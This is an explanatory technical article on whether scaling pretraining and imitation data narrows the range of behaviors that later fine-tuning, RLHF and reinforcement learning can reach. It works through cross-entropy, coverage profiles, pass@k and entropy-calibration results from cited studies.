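# Whether Scaling Imitation Data Narrows the Behaviors Available for Later Alignment

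## The training stages and the argument in question

Developers build most current language models, image generators and robot controllers in two steps. In the first, called imitation training, they train a model to reproduce a very large body of recorded data, such as web text, captioned pictures or the motions of a robot that a person steers. For language models, this step is usually called pretraining. In the second step, they tune the resulting model, called the base model, toward what people want from it, usually with far less data. This step includes alignment, which is work on whether a model answers honestly, refuses dangerous requests, or stops a robot arm when someone reaches into its path.

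One argument holds that training a model to imitate more thoroughly limits later tuning, because the model produces fewer kinds of behavior and tuning can only select among those. Whether this is right depends on how each training stage changes the model's probabilities, so this section describes the stages first.

### Imitation as next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

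Training applies the same arithmetic to text that somebody has already written. Take the text "cats chase mice", and let each word be one token. Suppose a half-trained model gives probability 0.1 to "cats" as the first token, 0.25 to "chase" after "cats", and 0.4 to "mice" after "cats chase". The cross-entropy loss for this text is

$$-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.25 - \ln 0.4 \approx 2.30 + 1.39 + 0.92 = 4.61.$$

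That is also $-\ln 0.01$, where 0.01 is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. Cross-entropy generally compares two full distributions, but Lambert points out in *Course Prereqs* that the true label at each position here puts all its weight on the token that occurs, so every other term drops out of the sum. The training program averages this loss over the corpus and changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower it.

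Training on "mice" lowers the probability of "birds" and "dogs", even though the loss contains no term for them. If training raises "mice" from 0.4 to 0.6, the combined probability of all other tokens falls from 0.6 to 0.4. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by rewriting next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The recorded token earns a reward of one divided by its current probability and every other token earns zero, so the others become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. Much of the intuition that imitation narrows a model comes from this effect.

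Roboticists call the same procedure behavioral cloning. A developer fits a policy (a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation) to a demonstrator's actions. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest case, in which an action's probability is the fraction of recorded visits to a situation where the demonstrator took that action. Diffusion models, the common kind of image generator, imitate differently. The training program adds random noise to recorded pictures, and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Less error at removing noise corresponds roughly to more probability on the recorded pictures.

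### What developers do after imitation

Toward the end of pretraining, many developers switch to cleaner, more carefully chosen text, a phase known as mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining but counts only the response tokens, so it is still imitation, on a small set of chosen examples.

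*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of tuning, puts the limit of SFT this way: it can reach anything a developer can demonstrate, and nothing that a developer can only judge. Preference tuning is for the second case. People (or other models standing in for them) compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the reason for working with comparisons, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the language model to raise

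$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes that movement more. Direct methods such as DPO skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but their formula still includes the frozen copy.

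In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes attempts at a problem, and an automatic check scores them, so no judge is needed. The check might be a comparison with a known final answer or a set of software tests. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that pass.

Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, applies the stages in this order. Lambert reports that it used about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe was standard when ChatGPT appeared, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, so developers have scaled up imitation after pretraining too. Some recipes use a different order. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, started with 100,000 or more worked solutions, went through large-scale RLVR, returned to SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a mixture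 of checked problems and preference rewards. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then merge them by having one final model learn from all of them.

The source of the outputs matters most to the argument. In RLVR, the model produces them itself. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so annotators can't choose an answer that the model never gives. SFT can add text the model didn't write. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that needed a round of SFT on its tool-call format before it produced any well-formed output that could be graded in reinforcement learning.

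### The argument

In numbered form it runs as follows.

1. More imitation data, more parameters or longer training concentrates a model's outputs on fewer kinds of behavior.
2. Later tuning mostly reweights outputs that the model already produces.
3. Some of the behaviors that alignment needs are among those lost to the concentration.

So scaling up imitation narrows what alignment can later reach.

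Suppose that a small base model, given a long task with contradictory instructions, stops and asks for clarification in one run out of 200. Annotators who compare a few thousand runs will see this and mark it as better, and tuning will then make it common. Suppose also that a larger model, which more closely imitates text in which people just get on with the job, asks for clarification only once in ten million runs, so annotators never see it or reward it. The behavior is still possible, because softmax gives every token some probability, but the model's coverage of it (how much probability it gives to the desired outputs) is too low for tuning to find it by sampling.

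Cha and Cho (2025) make a closely related argument in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. They require that "desirable behaviors must lie within the support" of the frozen reference model. Otherwise, they say, tuning fails in two ways: the model rarely samples the missing behavior, so the training data never contain it, and when the behavior does appear, the KL penalty counts against it. But they are writing about distillation, which trains a small model to copy a larger one and, in their account, preserves common behaviors while pruning rare ones. They therefore propose aligning the larger model before distilling it. Applying their reasoning to scale would require separate grounds for thinking that a larger model, or one with more training data, is also narrower.

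Overconfidence might provide such grounds. Wagenmaker and colleagues worry that a cloned policy commits too strongly to the actions in its training data where that data is sparse. They cite work on language models in which lower cross-entropy loss was associated with worse results after tuning.

The idea that tuning mostly reweights is older, and is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects the arguments for it: a thousand examples can turn a base model into a good follower of instructions, some methods train only added parameters that amount to less than 1% of the model,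 and sometimes a well-designed prompt is enough, with no change to the parameters. Critics answer that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more tuning, which is odd if the model had the ability from the start.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues blame the quarrel on undefined words such as "knowledge", and propose to measure the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program may use the model:

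$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $P$ the program, whose length includes any tuning data or added parameters it carries. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that need a long program without the model need only a short one with it. This is clearer, but it is not the claim the narrowing argument needs, because a short program can produce behavior that sampling almost never would. For example, one line of code can reverse the letters of every answer, but base models almost never write their answers backward.

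The version of the argument based on reinforcement learning is more accurate. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes successful behaviors already latent in the base model more likely, and that the pretraining mixture therefore determines which behaviors it can amplify.

The claim that alignment needs some of the lost behaviors is the least developed part of the argument. Supporting it requires examples of behaviors that a model trained on less imitation data would produce often enough to find, but a model trained on more would not. Behavior that nobody ever recorded is a poor example, because the model trained on less data would hardly produce it either, so its absence would reflect a gap in the data rather than an effect of scale.

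Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a claim about whether alignment lasts in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which is easy to confuse with this one. They treat a language model as a compressor of all its training data at once, in which large datasets dominate small ones. They argue that when later fine-tuning disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so the fit to the small alignment dataset worsens most and the model drifts back toward its pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and hold that it grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data. A model could have an enormous range of outputs, learn the desired behavior immediately, and still lose it in the next round of fine-tuning.

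### What "scaling" can mean

"Scaling imitation" covers at least four different changes, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from all of them.

Adding more varied data brings in kinds of behavior that the corpus lacked, but it can also make existing behaviors rarer. If one document in 1,000 shows a certain behavior and the developer doubles the corpus with documents that never show it, the share falls to one in 2,000, even though the number of documents that show it stays the same.

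The narrowing premise is most intuitive when a model makes more passes over the same or similar data. The corpus almost always contains only one recorded next token for any long context. On a first pass, the model does best by spreading its probability over what usually follows in similar contexts. Over many passes, it can lower the training loss further by memorizing the recorded token and pushing its probability toward 1.

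A larger model has more room to memorize and to represent rare patterns that a small model would have to merge or drop. These two effects push the range of behaviors available for later alignment in opposite directions. Developers tend to increase parameters and data together, so comparing a small model with a large one mixes the effects of several changes.

Finally, a developer can add more curated data. Wu and colleagues, for instance, follow 500 billion tokens of mostly general text with 100 billion tokens that contain much more reasoning. Filtering and selection change what the model is trained to imitate. A model that copies a narrow corpus perfectly will be narrow because of how the data was selected, however much of it there is.

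### The opposing expectation

Many researchers would start from the opposite guess, that more data contain more kinds of behavior, so scale widens the range available. They have a good argument based on the loss. Suppose that across the corpus "mice" follows "cats chase" 70% of the time and "birds" 30%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 at that position, while one that assigns 0.99 to "mice" and 0.01 to "birds" has a loss of 1.39. Training on each example raises the probability of its recorded token and lowers that of the other, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. In general, the cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data (how spread out the data are) plus the KL divergence of the model from the data. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so it can lower the loss only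 by bringing the model closer to the data, including their variety.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) expect a model's divergence from the data distribution to shrink toward zero as samples and model capacity grow. They argue theoretically that next-token prediction tends toward good coverage, which the model inherits from its corpus. On this account, a base model is about as broad as the human writing it was trained on, and any narrowing would have to come from another stage. Tuning is the obvious candidate. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes pretrained models as starting with a broad repertoire, which reinforcement learning then concentrates on a few high-reward behaviors. Wu and colleagues dispute a different step in the argument. They hold that a more concentrated base model can be a better starting point for reinforcement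 learning, so narrowing need not hurt even where it happens.

In the optimistic theory, Chen and colleagues assume that the class of models being trained contains one that matches the data distribution exactly, and that the corpus already gives good responses to the task a reasonable share of the probability. In their example, the data distribution produces a correct response 10% of the time. That may be a fair assumption for school mathematics. But examples of an assistant stopping to ask before it does something irreversible could make up a far smaller share of the corpus, and the coverage a model inherits from it would be correspondingly low.

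## What it means for a behavior to be available

A behavior such as asking for clarification is a set of outputs, because a model can word the question in thousands of ways. The probability of the behavior is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Any single long output is improbable, even if the behavior is common. For example, if a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, that exact answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, but the model may still give an answer with the same content almost every time.

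### Support and the number of attempts

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Because of softmax, a language model's support includes every text that fits within its length limit, so support alone rules nothing out. (Many programs discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which does put some texts out of reach, but a developer can turn that off.)

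The practical question is how many attempts it takes to see the behavior. If it has probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, it appears at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A behavior with probability 0.01 appears at least once in 64 attempts about 47% of the time. One with probability 0.000001 does so about 0.006% of the time. A 50% chance of seeing the behavior at least once takes 69 attempts for the first and about 693,000 for the second.

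Where an automatic check decides what counts as success, the average of this quantity over a set of problems is pass@k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way to estimate it: draw $n$ attempts at each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ successes, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all $k$-sized subsets that contain a success. Putting the observed success rate $c/n$ in place of $p$ looks simpler but gives too low an answer on average. With a true success rate of one half and two attempts, for instance, pass@2 is 0.75, while the shortcut averages 0.625.

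A model that solves more problems than another on the first try can solve fewer over many tries. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and solves the rest once in a million attempts, while model B solves every problem one time in ten. On the first try (pass@1), A solves 50% of the problems and B solves 10%. Within 64 tries (pass@64), A still solves about 50%, but B solves 99.9%. If later tuning uses sampled successes, B can supply them for nearly every problem.

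A very large $k$ makes the measure useless again. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that as $k$ grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems with any chance of success, so it measures only support. A large $k$ also rewards guessing. On a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing gives a pass@1000 of 63%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32 for this reason. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting the problems on which the success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

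"Coverage" has several meanings in this literature. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean pass@k, and reports that one coding model's coverage of a set of real software issues rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Chen and colleagues, whose theory takes up much of this section, use it for a comparison between a model and its training data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) applies the idea to the actions of robot policies. All of these meanings concern whether sampling can reach the wanted outputs.

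### Why lower entropy can be plain learning

Output entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi(y).$$

An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10.8 nats at every position. After "The capital of France is", a trained model should have an entropy near zero, because matching the training data requires putting almost all its probability on "Paris". Losing the other 49,999 continuations there does no harm. Most positions in ordinary text are like this, and only a few allow several reasonable continuations. Average entropy can therefore fall a lot while the model still gives substantial probability to the alternatives at those few positions.

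Entropy also doesn't depend on which outputs are good. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon" has the same entropy as one with those probabilities swapped. Entropy also measures variety in wording rather than in kinds of behavior. A model that always refuses, using 1,000 equally likely phrasings, has an entropy of 6.9. A model that refuses, complies or asks a question equally often, with one fixed phrasing for each, has an entropy of only 1.1, even though it has the wider range of behavior, which is what matters for alignment. So falling entropy alone doesn't support the premise that scale narrows behavior.

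### What cross-entropy charges for dropping a behavior

The cross-entropy loss grows without limit as a model's probability for something in the data approaches zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the mass-covering property. The loss penalizes giving probability to outputs absent from the data only indirectly, because doing so leaves less probability for outputs in the data.

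How much underweighting a behavior raises a model's average loss depends on how common the behavior is. Suppose that in some situation 1% of the recorded responses ask for clarification, but a model asks only once in a million. The model's loss on each of those responses is higher by $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ than if it matched the recorded frequency. Averaged over all responses, and after subtracting the small gain on the other 99%, the excess is about 0.08. Now suppose the behavior makes up one response in a million, and the model again underweights it by a factor of 10,000. The average excess is then about 0.000008, which would have little effect on training, so a model may drop a rare behavior with almost no increase in loss.

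### The coverage profile

Average loss is thus a poor guide to what happened to the rare responses. Chen and colleagues replace it with what they call the coverage profile. Write $\pi_D$ for the distribution that produced the data and $\hat\pi$ for the trained model. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of prompt-response pairs drawn from the data source for which the response is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the source, so a smaller value is better.

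Suppose the data contain three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the model gives them 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001. The model underweights the middle response by a factor of 2.9 and the rare one by a factor of 100. Both factors exceed 2, so $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is the two responses' combined probability in the data, 0.30. Only the rare response's factor exceeds 10, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ is 0.01, and the profile is zero for any $N$ above 100. The KL divergence, 0.18, is the average over the data of the logarithm of the data-to-model probability ratio, so it combines into one number the mild and severe underweighting that the profile separates.

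The profile determines how well Best-of-N sampling can do, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough to come within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the comparison distribution's reward. But for any model and any $N$, Best-of-N falls short of that reward by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$ on some task. This is a worst case, and on a particular task the responses that the model underweights may not be needed. Chen and colleagues also say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning, as opposed to Best-of-N, remain unclear.

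A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

In the example above with $N=100$, this gives an upper bound of 0.05, while the true value is 0.01. For long texts, the guarantee is impractical because getting the shortfall down to $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon}$ samples, and the divergence adds up over the tokens. A divergence of 0.02 per token adds up to 20 over a thousand tokens, which at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means about $10^{87}$ samples.

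Repeated sampling works far better than that in practice, and a small example suggests why. Suppose the data source emits 0 or 1, with 1 appearing on average once in a thousand draws. A training set of 500 draws has about a 61% chance of containing no 1s, in which case the best-fitting model gives 1 a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model has missed only a thousandth of the data's probability, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.001 for every $N$. A training set of 10,000 draws contains about ten 1s, so the model's estimate of their probability will very likely be within a factor of two of the truth, in which case $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is zero.

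The main theorem of Chen and colleagues extends this to general models. For a model that maximizes the likelihood of $n$ training examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\left(\frac{\log M(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right)+\frac{\log M(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for any $\varepsilon>0$. Here $c$ is a constant, and $M(\varepsilon)$ is the number of models it takes to approximate every model in the class to within $\varepsilon$ in log-probability, so it measures how flexible the class is. The left-hand part shrinks as $N$ grows. The right-hand part accounts for responses that the training set happened to miss, as in the 0-or-1 example, and it needs only a very coarse approximation of the class. Sequence length does not appear explicitly in either. The KL divergence has no such protection: even for a class of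 models with a single parameter, Chen and colleagues construct cases where it is at least the sequence length divided by $4n$. This is what they mean when they say that coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy. The proof rests on the logarithm in the loss. Every training example that a model underweights by a factor of $N$ costs it at least $\log N$ in likelihood, so a model that does this often cannot be the best fit.

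Another experiment tested the effect of length on small transformers that learned to find paths through graphs, with 8, 16 or 24 layers of nodes between start and finish. The KL divergence after training rose in proportion to the path length, but the coverage profile did not change with length.

On this theory, more data from the same source improves coverage, contrary to the narrowing argument. However, the theorem assumes that the class contains the true data distribution, and for a model flexible enough to memorize its corpus, $M$ can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful. The theorem also describes the best-fitting model, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which coverage under plain stochastic gradient descent worsens with sequence length, and show that normalizing the gradients removes the problem.

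For alignment, the assumption that the data cover the task is still the more serious gap. The guarantee's error grows tenfold if the wanted behavior makes up 10% of the data source's responses, and 100,000-fold if it makes up one in 100,000. The 0-or-1 example has the same weakness, since its coverage counts as good because the missing output is rare, but that output may be the one needed for alignment.

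### When lower loss means worse coverage

Chen and colleagues also built a task where coverage can get worse while loss keeps improving. They trained a small transformer on three kinds of graph in equal shares, then fine-tuned it on two of them, with 90% of the examples from one kind and 10% from the other. Each graph had four valid paths. In the common kind, the recorded path followed a rule based on odd and even node numbers, and in the rare kind it followed the reverse of that rule. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds apart, but doing so was too hard for the model to learn. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily. The coverage profile improved at first, was best when the model handled both kinds about equally well, and then got worse as further improvement on the common kind made the model worse on the rare one.

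A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. In it, the model can't distinguish the kinds and can vary only how it splits its probability between the two rules.

| Split between the rules | KL divergence | $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 96.5% |

The 90/10 model has lower loss and does better on first attempts, but it does worse over ten attempts. It reproduces the proportions in the data exactly, and its behavior is narrow because the corpus is uneven and it couldn't learn to tell the graphs apart. A more capable model that could tell them apart would avoid this trade-off, so the experiment shows that imitation can reduce coverage, but not that scale does.

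Similar results exist for full-sized language models, though they concern fine-tuning. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that as a model made more passes over a set of mathematics problems, its success over many attempts fell. The model had become overconfident, putting most of its probability on one answer per problem, so when that answer was wrong, further attempts mostly repeated it. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on OLMo-3 7B. Their method skips the training examples whose loss has already fallen the most and trains on the rest. On a set of short Python problems, pass@1 fell from 53.0% to 51.4%, while pass@16 rose from 74.7% to 78.8%. One mathematics benchmark showed no benefit. Where coverage improved, the models also tended to perform better after the same reinforcement learning, with first-attempt success up to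 four percentage points higher.

A developer who wants the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with the best coverage can't measure coverage directly, because the true probabilities $\pi_D$ are unknown. Chen and colleagues get around this with a tournament. They compare each checkpoint with every other one and count the share of held-out examples to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is the largest of these shares, and they choose the checkpoint with the lowest score. A checkpoint that no longer covers some part of the data loses to one that does, even if the first has a lower average loss. In the graph experiment, checkpoints chosen this way succeeded more often within $N$ attempts than those chosen by KL divergence.

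### What low coverage costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what a tuning algorithm pays when the base model rarely produces good responses. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the ideal tuned model $\pi^\star$ raises the probability of any response:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

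If tuning is meant to raise a response's probability from one in a million to one in two, the coefficient is at least 500,000. The number of responses that somebody has to judge is counted separately from the number that the algorithm has to draw.

An algorithm that seeks out informative responses can learn from a moderate number of judgments, however poor the base model's coverage. In the worst case, though, any algorithm must draw on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ samples unless it judges a large share of all possible responses or searches an exponentially large space of parameters. The proof uses a case with one good response among a great many. The algorithm gets no information about which response is good until it finds that response or guesses nearly the right parameters.

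The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to both limits. It draws many responses from the base model, and annotators judge a pair of responses only when the two differ in some way that earlier pairs did not. Annotators therefore needn't read a million transcripts to find one good response, but the base model still has to generate them. These results apply to a simplified model in which training adjusts only the last layer.

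An algorithm can need much less computation to find a good response if it works through the response in steps. Suppose a good answer requires 30 choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. Its chance of getting all 30 right in one attempt is then about one in a billion. Foster and colleagues show that if an algorithm can return to partial answers and explore from there, the computation it needs depends on the coverage of single steps rather than whole answers, provided that the ideal model can be written in a suitable step-by-step form.

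In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) looked for this bottleneck by using reinforcement learning to teach models a film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. That cut-off is specific to the setup, since a behavior at 0.5% still appears about once in 200 samples and a longer run might have succeeded. When the reward instead gave partial credit for getting closer to the quotation, training could teach behaviors whose starting probability was negligible. A behavior's availability therefore depends on the feedback as well as the base model. Partial credit is much harder to define for a behavior like admitting uncertainty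 at the right moment than for a known quotation.

Good coverage at the start can also disappear during tuning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) analyzes REINFORCE, the basic method behind most reinforcement learning of language models. It constructs a case where the base model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six, yet training drives that probability close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. This happens because REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its current probability, so a common and fairly good response can take probability away from a rarer and better one. The usual KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit real improvement takes effect only after the best response's probability has collapsed.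 The paper proves that a stronger penalty works if the developer regularly replaces the frozen reference model with the latest version of the model in training.

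## Whether larger language models have narrower outputs

The narrowing argument starts with a claim about base models, so it has to be tested on models that haven't been tuned, and the evidence from those models is weak. Larger base models have lower output entropy, but mainly because they predict better, and the few comparisons of whole outputs across model sizes show no consistent trend. Repeated training on a small dataset does narrow a model's outputs, and late training on curated text may too.

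### Why entropy falls as models grow

Suppose that after "cats chase", nature books always continue with "mice" and pet blogs always continue with "lasers", and that the two kinds of text are equally common. A small model that can't tell them apart gives "mice" and "lasers" a probability of 0.5 each, which is an entropy of 0.69 nats. A larger model that can tell them apart puts nearly all its probability on the right word, so its entropy is close to zero in both kinds of text. Across the whole corpus, it still predicts "mice" half the time and "lasers" the other half.

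Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove a general version of this. Once training with cross-entropy has converged,

$$\bar H(\hat\pi) = \bar H(\pi_D) + \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

where the bars stand for averages over token positions in the training data. The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss, so the model's average entropy equals its training loss. The proof imagines multiplying all of the model's scores by a number slightly above 1, which sharpens every distribution, or slightly below 1, which flattens them. If either change lowered the average loss, training would not have converged, and setting the rate of change to zero gives the equation. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed that the two quantities match after real pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

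Larger models have lower loss and therefore lower entropy, which approaches the entropy of the text from above. A model too small to fit its data is more uncertain than the data, which is the opposite of the overconfidence that the narrowing argument depends on. But the equation describes an average, so a model can still be too sure in some contexts and too unsure in others. It also covers only contexts taken from the training data, whereas a model generating text has to continue its own output.

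### Entropy over long outputs

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured what happens in that case. They call a model entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[-\ln\hat\pi(y\mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}[-\ln\hat\pi(y\mid x)].$$

The left-hand side is the model's entropy over its own outputs, and the right-hand side is its log loss on human text. The outputs are too spread out if the left side is larger than the right, and too predictable if it is smaller.

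The test covered four families of base models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with about 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems, starting with 128 tokens of human text and adding up to 1,024 more. Entropy per token rose as the outputs grew longer, while the log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. The base models' output distributions were thus too spread out, and became more so the longer the models wrote.

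Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in model size to the gap between entropy and log loss. The exponent was about -0.05 for the two text datasets and -0.3 for code, so a hundred times as many parameters would shrink the gap by about 21% for text and 75% for code. In the Llama 2 and Pythia model families, the exponents were about 0 for text and -0.2 for code. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, they were about -0.13 for text and -0.35 for code.

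Cao and colleagues' explanation starts from rare words and ideas. A model has to give some probability to items that occurred only once in its training data. If it generates one, it must continue from a context that was rare in training, so its next tokens become less certain. If the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, then after training on $m$ items, the chance of generating one that occurred only once shrinks roughly as $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For the code dataset, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of -0.33, close to the measured value. For text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, because a larger corpus keeps adding new rare items. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

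On this measure, scale does not make base models too narrow, but the extra entropy does not consist of useful behaviors. In samples from a 14-billion-parameter model, the passages with the highest entropy were incoherent, and those with the lowest were repetitive or copied from the training data. A model that becomes incoherent after 800 tokens is no more likely to show a useful behavior such as asking for clarification. Cao and colleagues measure diversity by log loss on human text because that loss is mass-covering, meaning that it penalizes a model for giving low probability to text that people write. By that standard, larger base models are more diverse.

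Developers usually deal with the drift by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, or by discarding unlikely tokens. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. Instruction tuning had the same effects on Qwen2.5, and it changed the larger models more, leaving the largest with too little entropy. Of the study's results, this comes closest to showing that larger models have narrower outputs, but it appears only after tuning and not in every model family. In Llama 3, tuning seemed to increase the calibration error, though Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer settings. They also prove that adjusting each token's probability according to the predicted entropy of what follows could in principle calibrate a model without increasing log loss, but the procedure is far too slow to use.

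### The conditional diversity gap

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) reach a seemingly opposite result. They gave each model the first three tokens of short passages from its training corpus and compared its next two tokens with the two in the corpus.

A corpus rarely contains many continuations of exactly the same prefix, so their measure pools similar ones. A separate network turns each prefix and each continuation into a vector. From these they build a matrix $K_X$ of similarities between prefixes and a matrix $K_Y$ of similarities between continuations, then multiply the two entry by entry. Two examples count as similar in the product only if both their prefixes and their continuations are similar. With $n$ examples, the score is

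$$\exp\left[H\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X\odot K_Y\right)-H\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K_X\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues. Subtracting the second term removes the variety that comes from the prefixes. The result is roughly an effective number of distinguishable continuations, and it equals 1 if every continuation is the same. The score grows with the number of examples, so only scores from samples of equal size are comparable.

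With 20,000 examples and plain sampling from the model's full distribution, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Training text | Model output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B | 339 | 297 | 12% |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 339 | 298 | 12% |
| Pythia, 1B | 263 | 242 | 8% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 266 | 236 | 11% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 266 | 240 | 10% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 260 | 239 | 8% |

Always choosing the most likely token lowered OLMo's score much further, to 219. A word count was consistent with the main measure. The training continuations for OLMo mentioned 95 different countries, while the sampled continuations mentioned 83 and favored a few of them more heavily.

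The gap also appeared in continuations of up to 64 tokens, but its size depended strongly on the length of the prefix given to the model. For GPT-Neo it was 11% with an 8-token prefix and a 64-token continuation, and under 2% with a 32-token prefix and a 16-token continuation. Instructions to an assistant are usually longer than a few tokens, so the larger figures probably overstate the gap in ordinary use.

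Later tuning can also easily recover much of the missing variety. Wu and Farnia sampled 1,000 completions of a sentence about a vibrant city in North America. Toronto made up 21% of them and Miami 2%. They then reweighted the samples to increase variety, which moved probability from common answers such as Toronto to less common ones such as Miami. Even before the reweighting, Miami appeared often enough to be sampled easily during later tuning.

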